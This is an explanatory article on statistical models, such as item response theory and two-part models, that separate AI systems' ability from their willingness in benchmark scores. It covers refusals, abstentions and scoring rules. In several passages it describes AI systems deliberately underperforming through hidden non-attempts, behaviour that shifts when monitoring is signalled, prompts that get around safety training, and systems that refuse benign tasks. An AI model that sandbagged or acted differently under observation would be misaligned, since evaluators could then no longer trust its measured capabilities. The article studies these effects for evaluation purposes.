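# Latent-variable models for separating willingness from ability in AI benchmark data

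## What a benchmark score mixes together

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers, developers and regulators use to test AI systems. The result is usually one figure, the share of items the system got right. A system can miss an item because it cannot solve it. It can also miss an item it could have solved, because it declined the request, withheld an answer it doubted, or gave a worse answer than it could have. If declined items count as misses, each of these misses lowers the figure by the same amount. Latent-variable models are statistical models that explain a pattern of results by quantities nobody observes directly. Some researchers use them to separate what a system can do from what it is willing to do in benchmark results.

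The distinction between ability and willingness matters to anyone who acts on the score. A low score on a test of dangerous chemistry is reassuring if the system lacks the knowledge, but much less so if it has the knowledge and refuses to answer, because a user may find a prompt that gets around the refusal.

### The score matrix and the logistic curve

Latent-variable models start from a score matrix. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), this matrix has one row per AI system and one column per item, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The book's data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, cover 4,416 systems and 21,176 items. Averaging a row gives the system's accuracy but discards the pattern of which systems solved which items. Sorting the rows by total score and the columns by how many systems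 solved each item often reveals a diagonal structure, in which strong systems solve most items and most systems solve the easy ones.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, turns that regularity into an equation. Each system has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Both are latent variables, which a computer estimates together by looking for values that fit the observed table. To get from these numbers to a probability, the models use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

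σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The simplest member of the family is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model. For system i and item j it reads:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. If a system has an ability of 1.2 and an item has a difficulty of 0.2, the gap is 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination as well, α, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

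P(correct) = σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

With a discrimination of 2, the same system has a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, on an item of the same difficulty. A system equally far below the item's difficulty has a probability of 0.12, compared with 0.27 under the 1PL. An item with higher discrimination therefore separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply.

Researchers currently use both the equation and its interpretation. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. The research group Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch AI's capability scale. A system at 150 on that scale has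 an expected score of 59% on the benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 72% on the one with a slope of 0.21.

In all of these equations, θ is the only quantity that describes the system, so anything that lowers the scores in a system's row tends to lower its estimated ability, even if the cause has nothing to do with skill. This is clearest in the 1PL, for which Truong and Koyejo prove that the total number of right answers contains all the information in a row about θ. Two systems with 56 right answers on the same 100 items therefore receive the same ability estimate, no matter which items they missed or why.

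Factor analysis, the other main tool, looks for a small number of shared latent variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between scores. It models each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that score. Each weight, called a loading, measures how strongly the score depends on that factor.

### Ability and willingness

Separating the two causes of failure requires a definition of ability that does not include willingness. Ability is the latent quantity that determines how likely a system is to solve an item if it tries. Willingness, written ξ, is the latent quantity that determines how likely it is to try.

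The condition "if it tries" comes from the philosophy of human abilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply it to AI, arguing that a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same account and distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it).

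Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. "Trying" in this sense requires no intention or inner effort. Their proposed behavioural test requires the output to change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and to stay the same when the evaluator alters something that does not. Suppose a user tells a system to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but if the user replaces 23 with 24 the output will still be 57, so the system was not adding. In their procedure, the evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and judges the capability on the rest.

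This works well for obvious non-attempts but less well for disguised ones. A system that finds the correct sum and then reports a number one too high would pass both parts of the test, and so would a system that makes the same mistake because it cannot find the correct sum. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone does not settle which explanation of an output is best, and suggest that evaluators may have to examine a system's internal workings. They also advise caution about any capability claim that rests on a narrow range of attempts.

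The distinction still helps explain what a change in training or testing does. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences, which developers use to make systems less harmful, mostly leaves a system able to produce hate speech but reduces how often it tries. Prompts that circumvent the training can bring the behaviour back. They argue that asking a system to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success when it tries. Both kinds of change affect the benchmark score, and the size of the effect does not show whether willingness or ability changed.

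Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, draw a closely related line by looking at the test conditions. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning facts about what a system would do under given conditions, much as fragility is a fact about what a glass would do if struck. A capability shows itself in how behaviour varies with the demands of a task. In arithmetic, these might be the number of digits and the number of steps. A propensity shows itself in how behaviour varies with incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification for a request, or whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. An evaluator measures either one by holding the system fixed, varying the relevant conditions and recording how the probability of the behaviour changes. (They also object to IRT when its users have no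 independent account of what makes items difficult.)

Willingness to attempt an item is a propensity in this sense, but the two distinctions do not match exactly. A system that abstains when it is unsure will attempt fewer items as they get harder, so the demands of the task affect its willingness as well as its chance of success. An evaluator can vary incentives and demands but has to infer willingness and ability, which requires an assumption about which conditions affect which quantity.

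A score also depends on whether the test covers a whole product or only the underlying network. Voudouris and colleagues note that a deployed product may surround the network with safety filters and hidden instructions, which they compare to a protective box around a fragile glass. If a filter blocks every answer on a topic, the product's measured willingness on that topic is zero, even though the network may answer freely when tested alone.

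### One score, many explanations

The basic problem needs only one line of algebra. Let w be the chance that a system tries an item and a the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If an item that the system does not try earns nothing, the overall chance of success is:

p = w × a

A success rate of 0.56 could come from a system that always tries and succeeds 56% of the time (w = 1, a = 0.56), or from one that tries 70% of the time and succeeds on 80% of its attempts (w = 0.7, a = 0.8). Any w between 0.56 and 1 fits the score equally well, with a equal to 0.56 divided by w. The score therefore implies that w and a are each at least 0.56, but it doesn't determine either value.

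Three imaginary systems each face the same 100 items. System A declines 30 items, answers the other 70 and gets 56 of them right. System B answers all 100 and gets 56 right because it can do no better. System C also answers all 100 and gets 56 right, but it could have got 80. It gives wrong answers to 24 items that it could have answered correctly.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Could get right if it tried on every item |
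|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 14 | 30 | 80, if its success rate on the 70 answered items also holds for the 30 declined ones |
| B | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56 |
| C | 56 | 44 | 0 | 80 |

All three systems have an accuracy of 56%. With System A, an evaluator who records declined items can at least see that it answered 70% of the items and got 80% of those right. But the 80% describes only the items that A chose to answer. If A declined the hardest ones, its ability across the whole benchmark is lower than 80%.

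B and C are harder to tell apart. C's 24 avoidable errors are hidden non-attempts, which appear in the score matrix as ordinary zeros. If B fails the same 44 items, the two rows are identical, and no calculation that uses only the rows can distinguish the two systems. The matrix also doesn't show whether C tried the 20 items it could not have solved, because those cells contain zeros either way.

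Differences of the first kind, between A and B, are easy to find in published results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 24% for the older o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini declined to give a specific answer on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Of the questions it answered, o4-mini got about 24% right, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Part of that gap may come from selection, since a system that abstains when uncertain tends to answer the questions it is more likely to get right.

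Refusal on grounds of content has a similar effect. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports something similar from running nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen systems. Seven systems came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

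Refusals accounted for part of the disagreement between tests, lowering agreement by about a quarter. They fell mostly on the tasks that called for manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores combine the ability and the willingness to persuade. They note that a score that counts refusals as zero describes the system as deployed, while one that excludes refusals describes it when it is willing. Most of the disagreement remained after they excluded refusals, so willingness is only one of the things mixed into such a score.

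### When a quantity is identified

Statisticians call a quantity identified when only one value of it fits the distribution of the data, given the model's assumptions. Identification differs from precision, which improves with more data. With 56 right answers out of 100, the underlying success rate p could easily be 0.50 or 0.62, while a million items would fix it very close to 0.56. But even a million items could not distinguish w = 1 and a = 0.56 from w = 0.7 and a = 0.8, because both pairs predict exactly the same results. In this simple model, p is therefore identified, but w and a are not.

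The evaluator can identify w for System A by recording which items it declined and assuming that every answer it gave was a real attempt. The same assumption gives the wrong result for System C, which answered every item but held back on some. How much more the evaluator can learn from a full score matrix, which covers many systems and items, depends on the model's assumptions about how ability and willingness vary across them.

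Some failures of identification are harmless. In the 1PL, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. In the 2PL, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, and the analyst chooses them by convention. Epoch AI requires the difficulties to sum to zero and the discriminations to multiply to 1, then shifts and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves but the comparisons between systems as meaningful. These comparisons hold because changing the zero or the unit preserves the order of the systems and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

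The freedom to trade ability against willingness is more serious because it can be used separately for each system. If B and C are both fully willing, they have the same ability, 0.56. If C's willingness is instead 0.7, its ability is 0.8, while B's is still 0.56. Both assumptions predict the same scores, but under the second, C is more able than B, and better incentives or a different prompt could bring C up to 80 right answers while gaining nothing with B. An analyst cannot settle this by convention, as with the zero of a scale, because how C would perform if it tried is a matter of fact.

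## How refusals and abstentions are recorded and scored

Before fitting a statistical model, an evaluator has to decide what to enter in the score matrix when a system declines an item. The evaluator can enter a 0, as for a wrong answer, leave the cell empty so that the item doesn't count toward that system's score, or enter a separate code for "declined".

System A got 56 of its 100 items right and 14 wrong, and declined the other 30. System B answered all 100 and also got 56 right. Both score 0.56 if declined items count as wrong, but A's score rises to 0.80 if they count as missing. If B had got 60 items right, it would beat A by 0.60 to 0.56 under the first rule and lose by 0.60 to 0.80 under the second. Giving declined items a separate code produces three rates for A: 0.56 right, 0.14 wrong and 0.30 declined. Ranking systems by these three rates requires deciding how much worse a wrong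 answer is than a declined one.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, answers its software cannot read and missing outputs as 0. Its reasons are that a licensing exam measures correct answers and that every system should be scored on the same number of questions. This rule is sensible for measuring how many correct answers a system delivers, but in an IRT model the extra zeros also lower the estimated ability.

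If declined items are left as empty cells, an IRT model estimates A's ability from the 70 items A answered, taking their difficulty into account. The model can therefore correct for A declining harder items, but not for A declining the particular items it would have got wrong. Responses are called missing at random if whether they are missing depends only on what was observed, and missing not at random if it also depends on what the missing responses would have been. A system that abstains when in doubt produces data that are missing not at random, and its estimated ability is too high.

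Refusals that depend on an item's topic are easier to adjust for, because the analyst can see the topic. LatchBio, which runs benchmarks of biological data analysis, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused almost every task on pathogen biology and none on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. But the analyst still needs some answers on each topic to make the adjustment. On one benchmark, the system answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and LatchBio found it difficult to compare its ability with an earlier system's.

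A separate code keeps all of this information, but it requires a statistical model that assigns a probability to each of the three outcomes. Some benchmarks also include unanswerable items, where declining is correct. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives credit for declining such an item only if the system's reason matches the defect in the question.

### The common summary scores

Most published results reduce the three rates to one number. Let c be the share of all items a system got right and r the share it declined, so the share it got wrong is 1 − c − r. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for four such scores. The table adds the usual form of penalised score, which deducts points only for wrong answers.

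| Score | Formula | System A | System B | B with 60 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | c | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Correct given attempted | c / (1 − r) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| F-score | 2c / (2 − r) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Penalised score, each wrong answer costs 1 | c − (1 − c − r) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Weighted score, each attempt costs 0.2 | c − 0.2(1 − r) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

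Using the correct rate to measure ability means assuming that the system would have failed every item it declined. Using correct given attempted means assuming that it would have done as well on those items as on the ones it attempted. The F-score, which SimpleQA uses, is the harmonic mean of the two. It equals c / (1 − r/2), where c is the correct rate and r is the share of items declined, so each declined item counts as half an item in the denominator. This is a compromise between the two assumptions, and no account of why systems decline items supports the figure of one half.

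The penalised score gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a declined item, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer instead scores −λ, this threshold becomes λ / (1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3. Pan and colleagues' weighted score subtracts a penalty for every attempt, including correct ones, so a penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 20%.

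Pan and colleagues also tested how the scores respond to caution. They ran five systems on SimpleQA with prompts that encouraged more or less declining. Between each system's least and most cautious runs, the correct rate and the F-score fell for all five systems, while correct given attempted rose for all five. The instructions had presumably not changed what the systems knew. (Their own proposal, the Refusal Index, requires a second run on the declined items.)

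The choice of score can change how models rank. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a penalised score in its factual recall benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*. In an earlier version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44 against 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off on factual questions, where its Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

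Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right. This is 14 out of 44, or 32%, for System A and 100% for System B. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered about 9%, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 4%.

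### One system, several scores

The largest differences come from products with safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used filters to screen prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. A flagged prompt led to either a refusal or a fallback answer from a weaker system, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI published results with and without the fallback answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with fallback answers, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

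The higher figure includes another system's answers to the refused tasks, so it does not treat refusals as missing. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three versions of the score for the successor. On SRE Bench, fallback systems helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks solved) with those 195 tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks that went through without a refusal, or 42%. The effect was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where counting tasks with fallback help as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%.

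Anthropic has published a comparison of two models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. As paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the models have identical weights (the numbers that training sets in a network), but their Terminal-Bench scores differ by 5.1 points because of the cybersecurity safeguards. The gap therefore cannot come from a difference in the networks' abilities.

### What leaves a mark in the record

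Vals AI could calculate both scores because it knew which tasks had triggered a fallback. The answers themselves do not always include that information. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the switch to the weaker system appeared as a separate event in the log, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited the weaker system's answers to Fable 5.

A refusal or abstention is usually visible in a system's response, but the reason for it may not be. When *JMed48k* removed the images from exam questions, systems in OpenAI's GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. Telling whether this was well-judged doubt or excessive caution required a separate test in which the systems had to guess.

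The timing of a refusal can help identify its source. On biosecurity tasks, LatchBio found that most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had blocked the prompt. On its other benchmarks, most came after the system had started work, typically after about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text) of output and four commands. The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that runs a system through a task. On one benchmark, the rate was 49.3% with one harness and 16.8% with another, so a refusal rate describes a system in a particular setup.

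Low effort means that a system tries, but works less than it could. Evaluators can easily record it when they set the level. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, for example, Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% at its maximum effort setting, and 78% and 77% at the next two. If a system reduces its own effort, the only trace may be a shorter response, which an easy item can also produce. A hidden non-attempt, like System C's avoidable errors, may leave no trace.

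### How graders misread declined items

Even a visible refusal has to be classified by a grader, which may be a list of phrases or another AI system. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a typical phrase rule, which records an abstention if the first sentence of a reply contains an expression such as "not sure", "cannot answer" or "unknown". Otherwise, the rule looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply. It would therefore mark a reply as wrong if it began "That is a hard question" and admitted ignorance in the next sentence, and it would record a correct answer as an abstention if the first sentence happened to include the word "unknown". The study also codes a reply as an abstention if the system reaches its length limit while still reasoning, even though it has tried the item.

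AI graders can read whole replies, but they make mistakes. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, an AI grader's verdicts on abstention matched human verdicts on refusal in 45 of 80 cases. The study instead used a phrase rule, with a separate category for hedged replies, which contain both a statement that evidence is missing and an answer. A code with only two categories would have to put these replies in one or the other.

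Evaluators also need a rule for replies that they cannot classify. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in systems that read images, drops unclear replies from the denominator on one benchmark and counts them as attempts on multiple-choice tests. Scoring errors can also raise a score. *Eywa* (2026) describes a scorer for a long-term memory test that can give credit for refusing an answerable question when the retrieved text lacks the exact wording of the correct answer. The paper's corrected score gives such refusals zero.

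In multiple-choice tests, software has to extract a letter from the reply. As a last resort, it often takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the text, which can make a reply with no usable answer look like a real choice. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that this rule would have contaminated up to 91% of some systems' extracted answers, nearly always by recording an A.

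### When refusals move

Rath mainly examines what happens to a score when training changes how often a system declines to answer. The study covers systems with at most 3.8 billion parameters that are trained on the answers of larger ones, a process called distillation. Rath tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes in which every item offers two people and an "unknown" option. In 12,148 ambiguous items, the text gives no basis for choosing a person, so "unknown" is correct. Another 12,148 items give enough context to identify the right person. Rath compared each distilled system with the same system before distillation and with a control trained on human-written answers to the same prompts.

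One distilled system, SmolLM2-1.7B trained on answers from Gemma-2-9B, owed most of its apparent improvement at using context to choosing "unknown" on items that had an answer. On items where the context contradicts the stereotype, it chose the stereotyped person 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the original. But it named a person on only 60% of these items, down from 99%, and among those answers the stereotype rate fell only from 44.5% to 39.9%. The overall rate is the product of the two (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24). Accuracy on the same items fell from 55% to 36%.

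Rath also measured how much refusals vary across repeated runs of the same system. The original systems answered the ambiguous items five times, with a little randomness in how they generated text. For Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini, fewer than 1% of refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in another. The figure was 14.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 27% for OLMo-2-1B. After SmolLM2-1.7B was distilled from Mistral-7B, it gave stereotyped answers on 12% to 16% of the items that the original had declined, about the same as in a repeat run of the original. For Gemma-2-2B, the loss of refusals exceeded the normal variation by 6 to 8 points. For the less stable systems, a refusal recorded in a single run is therefore weak evidence about willingness on that item.

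An attempt to restore the lost refusals gave the clearest separation of willingness from ability. Rath added correct refusals to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, as 1% to 7% of the total, and tested the resulting models on science questions that all had answers. With only the normal options, their accuracy was 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the original model. When Rath added the option "Cannot be determined", they chose it on 63% to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original.

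The system with 1% refusal examples had an accuracy of 0.77 without the extra option. With the option, it got 34% of the questions right and declined 63%. Counting the declined questions as wrong gives an accuracy of 0.34, and leaving them out gives 0.34 / 0.37, or 0.92. The first figure is far too low an estimate of the system's ability, and the second is too high because the system tended to decline questions it would have got wrong.

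## Models that separate attempting an item from solving it

Analysts of school tests have to decide how to treat questions that students leave blank, just as AI evaluators have to decide how to treat declined items. Over the past few decades, these analysts have developed statistical models with one part for whether the respondent tries an item and another for whether the attempt succeeds. Such models use the separate code for declined items.

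### The two-part model

The first part gives the probability that system i tries item j:

P(try) = σ(ξᵢ − cⱼ)

Here ξ is the system's willingness, and c is the level of willingness at which a system tries the item half the time. Items that many systems decline have a high c. The second part is the ordinary 2PL, applied only to the items a system tries:

P(correct if tried) = σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Multiplying the two parts gives a probability for each of the three outcomes:

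P(correct) = σ(ξ − c) × σ(α(θ − b))

P(wrong) = σ(ξ − c) × [1 − σ(α(θ − b))]

P(declined) = 1 − σ(ξ − c)

Suppose a system has θ = 1 and ξ = 0, and an item has α = 1 and b = c = 0. The system attempts the item with probability σ(0) = 0.50, and each attempt succeeds with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The system therefore answers correctly with a probability of about 0.37, answers wrongly with a probability of about 0.13, and declines with a probability of 0.50.

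This model adds structure to the earlier product of w and a. Declined items have their own outcome, so the data give direct evidence about w. Both w and a also follow curves whose parameters are shared across all systems or all items, so one system's results on an item help predict another's.

Fitting the model requires the likelihood, the probability of the observed table for given parameter values. If θ and ξ were known, the likelihood for one system would be the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. For one right, one wrong and one declined answer on three items like the one above, that is 0.37 × 0.13 × 0.50, or about 0.025. This product assumes that outcomes on different items are independent once θ and ξ are fixed.

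Since θ and ξ are unknown, the software averages the product over all possible pairs of values, weighting each pair by how common it is among systems:

Lᵢ = ∫∫ [∏ⱼ P(outcomeᵢⱼ | θ, ξ)] φ(θ, ξ) dθ dξ

The weight φ is usually a bivariate normal distribution, in which ability and willingness each follow a bell curve and have a correlation ρ. The software then searches for the item parameters, the spread of ξ and the ρ that maximize the product of all the Lᵢ. To fix the zero and the unit of the scales, the analyst sets both means to 0 and the standard deviation of θ to 1.

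*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) describes this version and calls it the Holman–Glas model, after Holman and Glas, who tried their procedure on data from a medical disability scale in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (2005). The psychometrician Frederic Lord had already suggested in 1983 that blank answers depend on a second trait, the test-taker's temperament, as well as on ability. Survey researchers use a similar quantity, which *Dealing with non-ignorable nonresponse in survey sampling* (Matei and Ranalli, 2018) calls the "will to respond".

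Matei and Ranalli say that using a single latent variable for willingness is possibly the strongest assumption in such models. The assumption is demanding for AI systems too. If every system tends to refuse questions on pathogen biology, a high c on those items accounts for it. But if one system refuses biology questions and answers hacking questions, while another does the reverse, no single value of ξ can describe either system. The analyst would need a separate willingness variable for each topic.

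### What the correlation does

The correlation ρ is the only link between the two parts. For fixed θ and ξ, the likelihood is the probability of the system's choices about which items to try, multiplied by the probability of its results on the items it tried. If ρ is 0, the average over θ and ξ also splits into two factors, and the ability estimates are the same as if the analyst had ignored declined items. Robitzsch points out that ignoring declined items is therefore a special case of the two-part model, which an analyst can test by fitting the model with ρ free and again with ρ fixed at 0.

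If the correlation ρ between willingness and ability is not 0, declined items help to estimate a system's ability because they indicate its willingness. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is 0.5. Systems two standard deviations below average in willingness then have an average ability of −1 instead of 0. The model combines this expectation with the answers the system did give.

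The adjustment shrinks as the system answers more items. Suppose a system with this low willingness answers 7 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and gets 5 right. Its most probable ability is 0.55 if the analyst ignores the declined items and 0.05 under the two-part model. If it instead answers 70 such items and gets 50 right, the two estimates are 0.86 and 0.76.

The adjustment is therefore largest for the systems with the fewest answers, where it relies mainly on the correlation between willingness and ability (ρ) in other systems. That correlation is a weak basis for judging a system with an unusual refusal policy, such as Claude Fable 5.1 in LatchBio's tests. If most other systems in the table declined items out of doubt, ρ would be positive, and the model would lower Fable 5.1's estimated ability because of its refusals. If the strongest systems also had the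 strictest safety training, ρ could be negative, and the same refusals would raise the estimate.

### When declining depends on the answer

The two-part model also assumes that, once θ and ξ are fixed, the chance of declining an item does not depend on whether the system would have got it right. Statisticians call this latent ignorability. Under this assumption, weak systems can decline more often than strong ones, but a system cannot pick out the particular items it would have got wrong, which is the purpose of abstention.

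In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) measured what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated 3,000 test-takers and 32 items, removed about 30% of the answers in different ways, and analysed the rest. The table gives the average error in estimated ability, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

| Which answers were missing | Scored as wrong | Ignored | Two-part model |
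|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45% of wrong and 15% of right answers | −0.38 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| 60% of wrong and no right answers | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |
| Answers from test-takers with low willingness, strongly correlated with ability | −0.93 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

The two-part model removed the error in the last case, for which it was designed, but ignoring the missing answers worked nearly as well there. When only wrong answers were missing, the two-part model overestimated ability by almost a full standard deviation, and scoring blanks as wrong was the correct approach. Ignoring missing answers worked less well in an earlier simulation, reported in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* (Glas and Pimentel, 2006), where it significantly increased estimation error and a model of the missing answers largely corrected the problem.

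An analyst with real data could not easily tell these last two cases apart. In both, the two-part estimate is about 0.93 higher than the estimate from scoring blanks as wrong, and the estimate from ignoring blanks is a few hundredths higher still. The cases differ only in where the true value lies relative to these estimates, which the analyst does not know. Pohl and Becker also compared measures of how well the two-part model fitted the data and found nothing to distinguish the two cases, as one would expect from a general theorem about missing data.

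Robitzsch prefers a more general model, the Mislevy–Wu model, in which the chance of trying an item may depend on the answer itself. In a simple form, it adds a term δ for items the system would get right:

P(try, if the answer would be right) = σ(ξ − c + δ)

P(try, if the answer would be wrong) = σ(ξ − c)

When δ is 0, this reduces to the two-part model. When δ is very large, the system never declines an item it would get right, so scoring declined items as wrong is correct. As an intermediate case, take δ = 2 for the system with θ = 1 and ξ = 0. It now gets 64% of such items right and 13% wrong, and declines 22%. Its success rate is 83% on the items it tries and would be 39% on those it declines, while its true rate over all the items is 73%.

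The score matrix contains no answers to declined items, so an estimate of δ depends on the shapes assumed for the curves and for the distribution of θ and ξ. Pan and colleagues also use a second run to estimate how closely a system's refusals track its errors, so they do not rely on these assumptions alone.

Robitzsch applied the competing models to mathematics results from PISA 2018, the international survey of 15-year-old students. The Mislevy–Wu model fitted better than the two-part model, and in most countries scoring blanks as wrong also fitted better than the two-part model. Whether students left an item blank depended much more strongly on whether they would have answered it correctly for items that required a written answer than for multiple-choice items, where students can guess.

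Robitzsch also argues that model fit should play only a minor role in the choice. If blank answers did not lower scores, a country could raise its result by teaching students to skip questions they were unsure about, which would make comparisons between countries unfair. The same argument applies to AI leaderboards, since a developer can train a system to decline items. But it is an argument about how to score a competition. An evaluator who wants to know what a system could do still has to estimate how it would have done on the items it declined.

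### Response trees

A response tree describes each response as a sequence of steps, with a separate latent variable for each step. The two-part model is a tree with two steps, but AI results may need three. A system first accepts or refuses the request because of its content, then answers or abstains because of doubt, and finally gives a right or wrong answer:

P(correct) = σ(ξ₁ − c₁) × σ(ξ₂ − c₂) × σ(α(θ − b))

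Suppose 20 of System A's 30 declined items were refusals and 10 were abstentions. It would then have accepted 80 of 100 requests, answered 70 of those 80 and got 56 of the 70 right. The three rates are 0.80, 0.875 and 0.80, and their product is the overall accuracy, 0.56. To fit the tree, the analyst replaces each item with three columns, one per step, and leaves any columns after a refusal or abstention empty. Software for IRT models with several latent variables can then fit the model to the expanded table.

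This tree gives refusals and abstentions their own latent variables, but it requires a grader who can tell the two apart, and the analyst must choose the order of the steps. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) puts knowledge first. In its model, a test-taker who knows the answer gives it, and one who does not either guesses or leaves the item blank, depending on a latent tendency to omit.

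The order of the two steps can change the conclusion a great deal. System A got 56 of 100 items right, got 14 wrong and declined 30. Suppose each item had four options and its guesses were random. If the tree starts with knowledge, three quarters of the guesses would be wrong, so 14 wrong answers imply about 19 guesses, of which about 5 were right by luck. That leaves about 51 items that the system could answer without guessing. If the decision to try comes first and is independent of knowledge, the same counts imply that the system would have got 80 right had it tried every item. Both trees reproduce the counts exactly. The tree that starts with willingness is more plausible for content-based refusals, and the one that starts with knowledge is more plausible for abstentions.

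### Latent classes and an entrance exam

The two-part model assumes for convenience that ability and willingness are normally distributed across AI systems, but they may not be. For example, one group of systems might almost never decline an item, while another declines often. Latent-class models instead divide systems into a small number of groups, each with its own level of ability or willingness, and estimate those levels and the size of each group.

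*A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (Bacci and Bartolucci, 2018) uses such a model to analyse an entrance exam that 1,217 students took at an Italian economics faculty in 2011. The exam had 36 multiple-choice items in logic, mathematics and verbal comprehension. A wrong answer scored lower than a blank, and students left 9% of the verbal comprehension items blank, 15% of the logic items and 39% of the mathematics items.

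In their model, ability can affect the chance of answering each item directly:

P(answer) = σ(γ₁θ + γ₂ξ − d)

The coefficient γ₁ measures how much the chance of answering depends on the relevant ability, γ₂ measures how much it depends on the general tendency to answer, and d corresponds to c. Each item has its own γ₁, γ₂ and d. Bacci and Bartolucci assume that ability and the tendency to answer are independent among students with the same gender, type of school and final mark, so any further connection between ability and blanks must appear in γ₁. In the two-part model with correlated normal distributions, the connection instead comes from ρ and has the same strength on every item.

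The model sorted students into three classes of ability and three of tendency to answer. About 13% of students were in a class with a very high tendency to answer, and gender, school and marks did little to predict who was in it. A version with every γ₁ set to 0 fitted clearly worse, so ability did affect which items students left blank. The effect was statistically significant for 14 of the 36 items, and in each case abler students were more likely to answer. Ten of these items were in mathematics, three in logic and one in verbal comprehension.

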